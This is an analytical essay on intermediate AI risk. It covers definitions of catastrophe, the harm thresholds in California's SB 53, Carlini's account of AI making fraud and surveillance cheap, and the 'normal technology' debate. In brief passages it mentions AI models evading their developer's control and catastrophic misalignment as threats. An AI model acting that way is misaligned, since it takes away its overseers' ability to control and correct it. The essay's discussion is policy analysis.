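# The Case for Taking AI Risk Seriously Without Assuming an Existential Catastrophe

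## What counts as an intermediate AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems will do harm. People may misuse the systems, the systems may pursue goals their makers never intended, or their spread may damage an economy without anyone planning it. The harms range from a biased hiring decision or a self-driving car crash to human extinction. Much of the best-known writing on the subject concerns the most severe harms, in which advanced AI causes an *existential catastrophe*, the permanent loss of humanity's future. A person can doubt that this will happen and still expect AI to cause harm on the scale of an epidemic or a financial crisis.

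*Intermediate AI risk* is a working name for the risk of AI-related harm that is a disaster by the ordinary standards of public policy but from which humanity could recover. The name has no established use, and related terms each have several. For example, two works on the subject differ by a factor of 500 or more on how many deaths make a "global catastrophe".

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. For example, if a language model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk in the fourth sense is $5,000 per consultation. In the definitions below, "risk" means the possibility of an unwanted event, and *expected harm* means probability multiplied by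 severity, summed over the possible outcomes.

### Existential catastrophe

The usual definition of an existential catastrophe, from the philosopher Toby Ord in 2020, is a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley adopt this definition in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. They call it a high bar because it excludes any catastrophe from which humanity ever recovers, even if the recovery takes many millennia.

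By Ord's estimates, even a full-scale nuclear war would probably not be an existential catastrophe. He put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war over the same period at about 5%. On those numbers, roughly one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. The rest would still be among the worst events in history. Shulman and Thornley expect a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia to kill billions.

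Extinction is the obvious way to destroy humanity's potential, but Ord's definition also includes a permanent collapse of civilization and a *lock-in*. A lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime, that no later generation can undo.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Kasirzadeh sets beside Ord's, concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Ord's concerns humanity. The difference doesn't matter for most dangers, but it might for AI. If machines replaced human beings and went on to flourish, that would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but arguably not under Bostrom's. Kasirzadeh, like most of the literature, defines the term by what happens to humanity, and this report uses it in that sense from here on.

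Ord also takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, as opposed to a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh disputes this and describes a second route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a shock makes it collapse permanently. The disagreement matters a great deal for how such a catastrophe might happen, but much less for ranking its severity, which depends only on the outcome. A permanent loss that destroys humanity's potential belongs at the top of the scale, however slowly it happens.

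### Global catastrophe

Terms for risks below the existential level are less precise. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an edited volume covering risks from asteroids to pandemics, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledge that the title phrase "lacks a sharp definition". They use it for risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify, but one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, does. These thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and the editors set no precise cut-off between them because one "does not appear needful at this stage".

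By this standard, global catastrophes are a regular part of history. The editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Shulman and Thornley use "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people, and they note that there has never been one. They set the threshold so high because they want to calculate an American's chance of dying in such an event, which requires a minimum share of the world's population that it kills. A probability taken from one of these works would therefore be badly wrong if applied to the other's definition.

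In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) instead call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the global population, spreads over a wide area and still allows recovery. That is about 800 million people, but they need only be affected, and the examples include mass unemployment and surveillance as well as plague. Another example, a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial systems, would fall short of that number in most countries, because only India and China have at least 800 million inhabitants.

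Death tolls are a crude measure. Bostrom and Cirkovic instead classify harms by *scope* and *intensity*, with probability as a possible third axis. Scope can be personal, local, global or trans-generational, and intensity can be imperceptible, endurable or terminal. The loss of one hair is personal and imperceptible. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a global warming of 0.001°C is global and imperceptible. Global catastrophic risks are those that are at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity, and existential risks are an especially severe subset of them.

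The grid shows that "global catastrophe" is too narrow a category here. A recession and a genocide both fall outside it because they are local, though any government would count either as a disaster.

### A five-level scale, and two flaws in it

A scale that reaches further down comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks by the Delphi method, a survey in anonymous rounds that lets participants revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The scale has five levels and covers ten kinds of harm, among them damage to infrastructure, to democratic norms and to privacy. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published it in full. Its entries for physical harm and for direct financial loss are these:

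| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion and above |

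The top level, level 5, is too wide because it includes both an epidemic with 1.1 million deaths and human extinction. When an expert gives a risk a 10% chance of reaching level 5, the answer doesn't show how much of that 10% is for disasters that humanity would survive, which are the ones that matter to an argument about intermediate risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is lenient. They contrast their 1 million deaths with the 800 million used in an earlier forecasting study, and give this difference as one reason the forecasters' probabilities were lower.

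In the right-hand column, level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. Level 5 originally began at $10 billion, but the researchers found in pilot tests that this was too low. Estimates already put the annual damage from some of the listed risks above $10 billion, and work on global catastrophes tends to start from at least $100 billion. The researchers raised the floor of level 5 but left the ceiling of level 4 where it was. The resulting gap is awkward because it starts at $10 billion, the figure those damage estimates exceed.

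The same episode shows that the scale is ambiguous. Experts had to estimate how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, which could mean harm from one event of that size or the total from many smaller ones. The researchers used yearly totals to justify moving the threshold. An expert who pictured a single explosion or outbreak would have been answering a different question from one who added up five years of fraud.

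A less visible problem is that the ratio between the death and dollar columns changes from level to level. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Taken literally, the scale makes a death count for a tenth as much in a huge disaster as in a moderate one. (Both of the markers in *Global Catastrophic Risks* work out at $1 million per death.) This surely reflects a choice of round numbers rather than an attempt to put a price on life. Saeri and colleagues concede that the entries at a given level may not be equivalent. In their more striking example, level 5 also includes "authoritarian lock-in", which they suggest might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They add that small changes to these anchors could push individual risks across the 10% line they use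 to report their results.

### The working range

Still, the scale has a useful dividing line between levels 3 and 4. The working range for intermediate AI risk starts there, at about 100 deaths or $100 million in losses, and extends to any disaster from which recovery is possible. It also includes many small harms that add up to as much.

The lower limit is a convention. An event that kills 110 people is no different in kind from one that kills 90, and a government may well hold an inquiry after ten deaths. But the limit keeps the category from including every product fault. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that Grey and Segerie cite, holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Many of these, such as a single car crash or an unfair loan decision, matter to the people involved but fall far below the intermediate range individually, and enter it only if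 there are enough of them.

A disaster is too severe to count as an intermediate risk only if humanity never recovers from it. If an AI disaster killed 5 billion people and the survivors took two thousand years to rebuild, it would still be an intermediate risk. The term sounds perverse for something far worse than any event in history, but it follows from defining existential catastrophes as permanent. Death tolls in the intermediate category span more than seven orders of magnitude, from a factory explosion to the death of most people alive, so a claim about "intermediate risk" in general means little without a number.

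The upper limit also depends on whether a ruined civilization will eventually recover, which nobody can observe at the time and which may stay uncertain for centuries. Grey and Segerie point to work that finds a collapse without recovery possible but extremely improbable. If that is right, even most collapses of civilization count as intermediate risks, and the existential category consists mainly of extinction and lock-in. If it is wrong, much of the upper end of the intermediate range belongs in the existential category. This uncertainty hardly affects the lower end, since no one thinks that a disaster with 500 deaths would by itself settle the fate of humanity.

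Damage to institutions is hard to measure in deaths or dollars, but the Delphi scale offers a way to compare it with other harms. Level 4 includes the "breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover", while level 5 includes worldwide collapse of democracy and lock-in. An AI-assisted coup in one country that later citizens could reverse therefore ranks at the same level as mass casualties, within the working range for intermediate risks.

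### Where lawmakers have drawn the line

California put a threshold of this kind into law with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law applies to companies that train *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of such models and a milder successor to a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

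The statute's term is "catastrophic risk", and its definition has several parts that must all hold. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

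- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" must involve both large-scale harm and one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a policy organization, lists the casualty figure and the kinds of conduct side by side, as if any one of them were enough. A frontier model that escapes its developer's control but does little damage does not pose a "catastrophic risk" on that account. The law also has a second category with a much lower bar, the "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that causes a single death or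 bodily injury. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

The number 50 was changed during drafting from more than 100 people, while the $1 billion figure stayed the same, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final figures work out to $20 million per casualty, twenty times the ratio at the bottom of the working range. The law's threshold is therefore slightly below that range for people and well above it for money. An AI-enabled theft of $400 million with no injuries is an intermediate harm but falls below California's threshold.

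The definition determines which risks the largest developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must address publicly. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. Crossing the line does not make a model illegal. Lawmakers could probably accept so low a number because a duty to look for dangers is much less burdensome than a ban.

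SB 53 also contains a test of *marginal risk*, the harm that AI adds beyond what would happen with the tools already available. The definition excludes risks from information a model gives out if that information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Any definition of AI risk needs a similar test, because otherwise it would include every crime whose perpetrator had consulted a chatbot.

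Legislators must also choose how strong a link to require between the developer and the disaster. New York's RAISE Act was still a proposal when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with California's measure. At that point, its liability standard was narrower than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A one-in-fifty chance of an outbreak could be a foreseeable and material risk, but it would be hard to describe the outbreak as a probable consequence. Two laws with the same casualty figures could therefore cover quite different cases.

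California's threshold is in effect 51 people. None of the definitions above, from that one up to Ord's, requires extinction.

### Three hard cases

An engineered outbreak that kills two million people clearly counts as an intermediate risk under the working definition, because anyone would call it a disaster and humanity has recovered from worse. The other definitions disagree about how to classify it. On the Delphi scale it is catastrophic, with twice the deaths needed to reach that threshold. Under Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition, it falls in a range they left vague, unless the economic losses reach $10 trillion. Under Shulman and Thornley's, a global catastrophe would require 2,500 times as many deaths.

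Under California's law, the risk of an outbreak that kills two million people qualifies if the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon beyond what public sources offer, but not if the culprits got only information they could have found in a library. Under the working definition, too, the outbreak counts as an AI risk only to the extent that AI made it more likely or more deadly.

A permanent worldwide dictatorship that came to power with few deaths would be above the intermediate range, even though its death toll would fall below the range's lower limit. It would be an existential catastrophe, assuming the regime prevented humanity from achieving what it otherwise could have. Grey and Segerie class a stable, unremovable totalitarian regime as existential outright, and lock-in is at level 5 on the Delphi scale.

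Bostrom and Cirkovic classify every existential risk as a global catastrophic risk. Under Shulman and Thornley's definitions, some existential risks are not, because a bloodless dictatorship can destroy humanity's potential while killing far fewer than 5 billion people. SB 53 would not cover such a dictatorship, because its definition is based on casualties and property damage.

Whether a world dictatorship counts as an intermediate or an existential disaster depends on whether it is permanent. One that fell after eighty years would be an intermediate disaster, though one of the gravest imaginable. When it took power, it might look exactly like a permanent one. Someone can think AI-assisted tyranny is worth preventing without deciding whether it would be permanent, but the answer affects how strongly the worry supports an argument that sets existential risk aside.

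*Three hundred million people each lose $5.* The total is $1.5 billion, fifteen times the lower limit, so the working definition includes this case if AI caused the loss. This is the least comfortable of the three results. On the grid of scope and intensity, the harm is imperceptible to each person, so it falls outside the catastrophic corner however many people it affects. On the Delphi scale, the total loss is "severe" but each person's loss is "negligible".

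Whether California's law applies depends on how the loss came about. If one AI agent, with no meaningful human oversight, took the $1.5 billion in a single fraudulent campaign, that could be one incident of theft by false pretense with more than $1 billion in losses. If the same sum were lost through 300 million unconnected billing errors, the law's definition would not apply because there would be no single incident. The working definition treats the two cases alike, because a government that ignored the second would be overlooking $1.5 billion of damage to its citizens. Philosophers dispute whether tiny losses add up morally as they do financially, and a definition cannot settle that dispute.

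## The argument, premise by premise

The case for taking intermediate AI risk seriously has four premises, and none of them mentions extinction:

1. AI makes some identifiable severe harms more likely, or larger, than they would otherwise be.
2. The probability of those harms is not negligible.
3. Harms of that expected size get serious attention when they come from other sources.
4. Feasible measures would reduce them at an acceptable cost.

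The conclusion is that AI risk is a serious concern whether or not AI could end humanity.

The claim that AI makes severe harms more likely or larger is about marginal risk. A critic could refute it by showing that, for each harm on the list, people would have done as much damage with older tools, or that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, so the harm stays level or falls. But the premise concerns only *some* harms, so even if AI added nothing to the danger of biological weapons, fraud could still support the argument.

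The larger a harm is, the less probable it has to be to matter. A 1% annual chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $1 million a year, which few national governments would notice. A 1% annual chance of a million deaths is 10,000 expected deaths a year. To refute the second premise, a critic has to show that the probability is tiny relative to the damage. A long record of heavy use without disasters would support that claim, but it would be weak evidence about more capable systems.

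In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on probabilities of AI risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from many similar past events, and poker players can calculate odds from an exact model of the game. Forecasters of AI risk have neither, so their estimates rest on personal judgment and often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection is strong against probabilities of extinction but much weaker against estimates of fraud, for which banks have decades of loss figures. For an AI-assisted epidemic, its strength is somewhere in between.

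The comparison with other sources of harm is an appeal to consistency. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, uses aviation as its example. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new airplane before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it, how airlines maintain it and where it can land. Anyone who thinks these rules are proportionate to the danger of crashes has to explain why an equal danger from AI deserves less regulation. But governments don't treat all dangers alike. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long-standing complaint that governments invest far too little in preventing pandemics. The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about what governments have good reason to do than about what they do. A critic could still argue that regulators overreact to plane crashes, or that airplanes and AI differ in a relevant way.

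The fourth premise is the hardest to assess in general, since each measure has different drawbacks and effects. A measure against a harm can fail because it doesn't work, has drawbacks that outweigh the harm it prevents, or makes matters worse, as when a restriction keeps a defensive tool from hospitals but not from criminals. But if all the existing measures failed, that would be a reason to look for better ones.

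### Carlini's ruthlessly efficient machines

The fullest example of such an argument is *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025). Carlini, a security researcher, wrote it in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He addresses the essay to his 2019 self, who went to a dinner at OpenAI to argue that the company was being too cautious about its language model GPT-2. He still thinks GPT-2 was harmless, but only because it was incompetent, so its harmlessness was no guide to later models.

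Carlini argues that many abuses stay rare because they take human labor. Labor is expensive, and people sometimes refuse to do cruel or illegal work. Capable AI systems could remove both limits.

*Spear phishing*, for example, is a fraud in which the attacker researches a victim and poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a boss or a bank. A human attacker may spend hours or days on each victim, so the fraud is profitable only against valuable targets. A language model could do the research and carry on long conversations for a small fraction of the cost, and Carlini notes that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. The attacker also wouldn't need accomplices willing to rob the elderly. Carlini adds that attackers could train a model to get better at fraud with the same technique developers use to make chatbots' answers more appealing.

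Surveillance has also come to need fewer people. In 1900 a government needed a team of people on the street to follow a dissident. By the 2000s one person at a desk could track someone all day, but that person still had to be paid and could refuse the work or go to the press. If AI does the watching, the government no longer has to pay that person or worry about a leak from them.

Carlini extends the reasoning to concentrated wealth, to autocrats who would need fewer supporters to stay in power, and to lone attackers who would no longer need accomplices who might report them. He also expects companies to use AI for work it does badly, just because it is cheap. He isn't particularly worried about one failure that costs billions, but he finds it entirely plausible that AI could do a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. On job losses, he sees at least a 10% chance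 that US unemployment exceeds 10% within five years, unless legislators or others intervene.

The essay is strongest on the first premise, because it explains why familiar harms would grow. Carlini writes much less about probability and deliberately leaves most questions about remedies for later. The explanation also has a gap, because defenders can use the same efficiency. A bank can run a model over every incoming message about as cheaply as a fraudster can use one to write them. Carlini cites research in which AI-enabled phishing worked significantly better than standard templates, but cheaper and better attacks don't guarantee larger losses. This objection is more convincing for fraud than for surveillance, because a dissident probably gains much less from cheap AI than the government does.

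Carlini places these harms on a single spectrum of AI capability with what he calls Doom, roughly human extinction or a permanent loss of autonomy. As of March 2025, he thought that phishing at scale needed models not much better than existing ones, mass surveillance slightly better models, and mass unemployment quite a bit better ones. Doom lies further along the spectrum. He concludes that it is "strictly less likely" than the lesser harms and would come strictly after them, and that people who worry about either should be allies. In a later talk, *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), Carlini compares the two camps to protesters at a coal plant, one group complaining about soot and the other about climate change.

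The conclusion about likelihood is only partly sound. If every route to extinction passes through some serious lesser harm, extinction can't be more probable than *at least one* such harm occurring. It could still be more probable than any particular one, because AI might conceivably kill everyone without first causing mass unemployment. Carlini accepts that his argument would fail if AI went from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks, because people would have no time to react to the lesser harms. One of his threats, companies giving AI work beyond its abilities, also fits the spectrum badly, because the harm comes from the AI's weakness and better models might reduce it.

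An intermediate case doesn't depend on the spectrum, because cheap fraud would cost its victims just as much even if extinction by AI were impossible. Carlini needs the spectrum to persuade people that policies against the nearer harms would later help prevent Doom. A reader can accept his account of phishing and surveillance without accepting this further claim.

### Two arguments that look similar

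Some people argue that even a small chance of extinction is enough to justify work on AI safety. One of them puts the chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years at 2.76% and calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1% would be worth $1 trillion. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and will probably grow at least tenfold if humanity survives another century, so the writer values survival at $1 quadrillion or more, and 0.1% of $1 quadrillion is $1 trillion.

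Both this argument and the intermediate case appeal to people who doubt that AI will kill everyone, so they are easy to confuse, but the $1 trillion here depends entirely on extinction. If the worst possible outcome were a disaster costing $1 trillion, the same 0.1% reduction would be worth $1 billion, and if AI could not cause extinction at all, the calculation would give no reason to act. The writer contrasts extinction with the mundane risks that the intermediate case is about, which have limited costs and which people can usually reverse.

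Another argument, from the research group AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The same list gives a counterexample. Continuing to produce the world's electricity has a large impact compared with stopping, yet people don't regard electricity producers as an existential risk for that reason. Minor changes can also have large impacts, so the same reasoning might imply that people should avoid even ordinary actions such as leaving the house.

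The electricity example is a weaker objection to a claim about lesser disasters. Electricity has caused fires, electrocutions and deadly pollution from coal plants, so governments regulate it. But inspectors check wiring and smokestacks because someone identified those hazards. If they had known only that electricity would change everything, they would not have known what to check. This is why the first premise of the intermediate case requires *identifiable* harms.

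*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* relies on the speed of change as well as its size. Its first premise is that AI will probably change life on Earth more in a short time than anything since our species began. Its second is that people find rapid change hard to steer, especially when powerful groups have conflicting interests. It concludes that the result could be terrible for human flourishing. Electricity is a weaker counterexample here, because electrification took decades and left time to correct mistakes. But the argument requires much stronger assumptions about the pace of change than the intermediate case does, and it shows only that a very bad outcome is possible. The practical advice that follows is therefore general, such as having governments that can respond sensibly to surprises and understanding the technology as deeply as possible.

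### How strong a conclusion?

People who agree that AI risk is a "serious concern" may still disagree about what to do. The phrase could stand for any of four conclusions:

| Conclusion | In practice | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials and voters treat the harms as a real issue | A credible route to severe harm |
| Research | Funders pay for work on how likely the harms are and what would reduce them | Uncertainty that further study could reduce |
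| Preparedness | Governments and companies build defenses and warning systems in advance | Measures that help in many possible futures at a modest cost |
| Binding restriction | The law stops developers from training or releasing some systems | Evidence that the restriction works and is worth more than it costs |

California's SB 53, with its duties to publish and report, falls between preparedness and restriction.

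Preparedness can also include getting ready to restrict AI development. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a public statement whose signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, but that the companies wanted the option of one.

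LawAI, a legal think tank, also argues for keeping options open. It assumes a real possibility that AI will bring a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years. But the intermediate case can justify many preparations without that assumption. For example, better defenses against AI-written fraud would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

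### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept many of the harms but reject most of the restrictions. They call AI "normal" to compare it to electricity and the internet, whose large effects arrived gradually as people adopted them. They list massive job losses in specific occupations, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the harms AI may bring. They think such harms are "extremely serious" but unlikely to be existential. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

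Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic *misalignment*, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The actual odds were either 0% or 100%, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk can therefore still justify research, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on misalignment.

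They object to relying on safeguards inside AI models because a model often lacks the context to recognize misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is marketing a product or stealing passwords. They would put the main defenses in email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and user training. For biological weapons, they favor controls on dangerous materials and equipment. Those controls would work however the attacker got the information, so they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

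That denial goes too far. If AI made biological attacks more frequent, it would add marginal risk even with the best defense unchanged, and governments would have reason to spend more on that defense. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, since they would welcome any urgency that AI added to neglected problems such as pandemic prevention.

They call their overall strategy *resilience*, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Much of it consists of "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops: protecting the free press and whistleblowers, building technical expertise in government, funding research and setting up early warning systems. They also cautiously recommend promoting competition and the open release of AI models, though they admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

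They oppose *nonproliferation*, the policy of limiting how many people and organizations can get powerful AI. They think it would concentrate the market, leave many applications with the same vulnerabilities, and fail badly if someone leaked a restricted model. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, the intermediate case is stronger than the existential one, because it is harder to reasonably deny that AI can make fraud cheaper than to deny that it might exterminate humanity.

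Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) examines whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson agrees with them about AI's slow economic effects but thinks that capabilities that even its developers didn't foresee make its risks abnormal and justify extraordinary regulation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they give three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts activity because of anticipated harms, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

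They also concede a good deal to Thompson. An attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, so slow economic change doesn't protect anyone from misuse. They think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But because freely downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones, they argue that restrictions mainly delay attackers, and that governments should use that time to strengthen defenses.

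Resilience has feasibility problems too. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government's record on it is underwhelming, because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Even a technically easy measure may be politically infeasible. They also claim that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, although their own 2025 list of resilience policies included transparency requirements for developers.

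The sharpest criticism has come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the idea that society can deprioritize "speculative" risks and the expectation that adoption will be slow. The forecasters think the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and they cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two figures probably measure different things, but the speed of adoption matters because fast adoption would leave less time to build defenses.

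Other critics object to the reasoning more than to the policies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is normal, but its author thinks the policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down one's own defenses. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labor displacement.

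The two camps agree on several policies despite their different forecasts. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Carlini first drafted, both support mandatory transparency about safety measures, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also agree that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems.

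### From weak agreement to strong measures

Carlini openly wants as many people as possible to agree that AI poses a problem, but he separates this from agreement about what to do. He would count it as a win if every reader accepted the risks and they disagreed only about the response. They could then decide whether to turn the "safety dial" up to 7 out of 10 for the lesser harms or to 11 to prevent Doom. A skeptic might suspect advocates of treating agreement that AI deserves attention as agreement to restrict it, but Carlini doesn't count worry about phishing as support for an 11. However, he does hope to extend policies against nearer harms to Doom, and he suggests that a pause in AI development might follow if society can't prevent the nearer harms. People who had agreed only to modest measures, such as better email filters, might object to these further steps.

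Narayanan and Kapoor want advocates of extraordinary intervention to state their limits in advance, including whether they would restrict freely downloadable models, require approval for every release, or control the movement of researchers between countries. If advocates can't answer, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the demands to keep growing as AI improves.

They cite the history of encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their communications, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and commerce.

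The case for restricting encryption had much the same structure as the intermediate case. Criminals could benefit from encryption, and some of their crimes were serious. The case was weak because the remedy would have deprived everyone else of secure communications, and more evidence about crime would not have changed that.

Anyone who argues straight from the danger of AI to a ban can fairly be accused of bait and switch, but the four premises don't require that step. An advocate of licensing has to show that it would prevent harm that better filters, screening and software updates would not. That may sometimes be possible. If hospitals needed three months to repair flaws that a new model could find, delaying its release by three months might well be justified, but keeping it off the market permanently would require a different argument.

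## Why extinction is thought to be different, and whether the argument needs it

Much of the writing on AI risk treats extinction as far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors. The best-known reason comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to pick the one between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

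Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Counting only deaths gives the opposite answer, because in a world of 8 billion people the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit also counted the future that those 80 million people could have had by rebuilding civilization. The Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If this possible history were a day, he wrote, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far.

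Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), put numbers on the idea. If a billion people could live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lived about a century, the future would contain 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. This is his most conservative estimate. If future minds ran on computers across the accessible universe, he puts the minimum at 10^52 lives. Even if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he calculates, a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His own inputs give a result ten billion times larger still, but the slip doesn't affect his argument.)

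Bostrom derives a rule from these numbers that he calls *maxipok*: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, an outbreak that kills two million people matters only if it changes the chance of an existential catastrophe. He restricts the rule to people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he calls it a rule of thumb because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral goal. Still, he thinks altruism is too scarce to use on projects that do far less good.

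### Three premises the intermediate case can drop

Parfit's conclusion depends first on the value of future lives. Bostrom assumes that a life of a given length and quality counts the same whenever it occurs, whether or not the person already exists, and that two such lives count twice as much as one. Many people disagree. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Someone with this view can still think extinction is terrible, because it kills everyone alive. But they would probably think the first difference in Parfit's comparison is greater, because the second adds only 80 million deaths to 7.92 billion.

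The argument also assumes a long future, which is unlikely if the risk of extinction stays high. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to last only about five centuries, however long the Earth stayed habitable. In one model from a post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of a single century and r is the risk per century. With r at 20%, a cut of one tenth is worth half a century, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth five centuries. At today's population, five centuries comes to tens of billions of lives, far fewer than 10^16. Anyone who thinks the risk is high now can reach Bostrom's numbers only by assuming that it will later fall to almost nothing and stay there.

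Finally, Parfit's argument depends on humanity recovering from the war that kills 99%. If the 80 million survivors never rebuilt civilization, both wars would destroy the future, and the difference between them would be much smaller. The recovery also has to be nearly complete. If the survivors' descendants remained permanently fewer or poorer, the first war would also cause part of the loss that Parfit attributes to the second.

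The case for taking intermediate AI risk seriously requires only that the deaths and losses of present people matter, so it needs none of these premises. A person who gives no weight to bringing future people into existence can accept it, and so can someone who expects humanity to die out within a few centuries. Recovery still determines whether a disaster counts as intermediate, but the reason to prevent the disaster doesn't depend on recovery. If the survivors turned out to be unable to rebuild, there would have been even more reason to prevent it.

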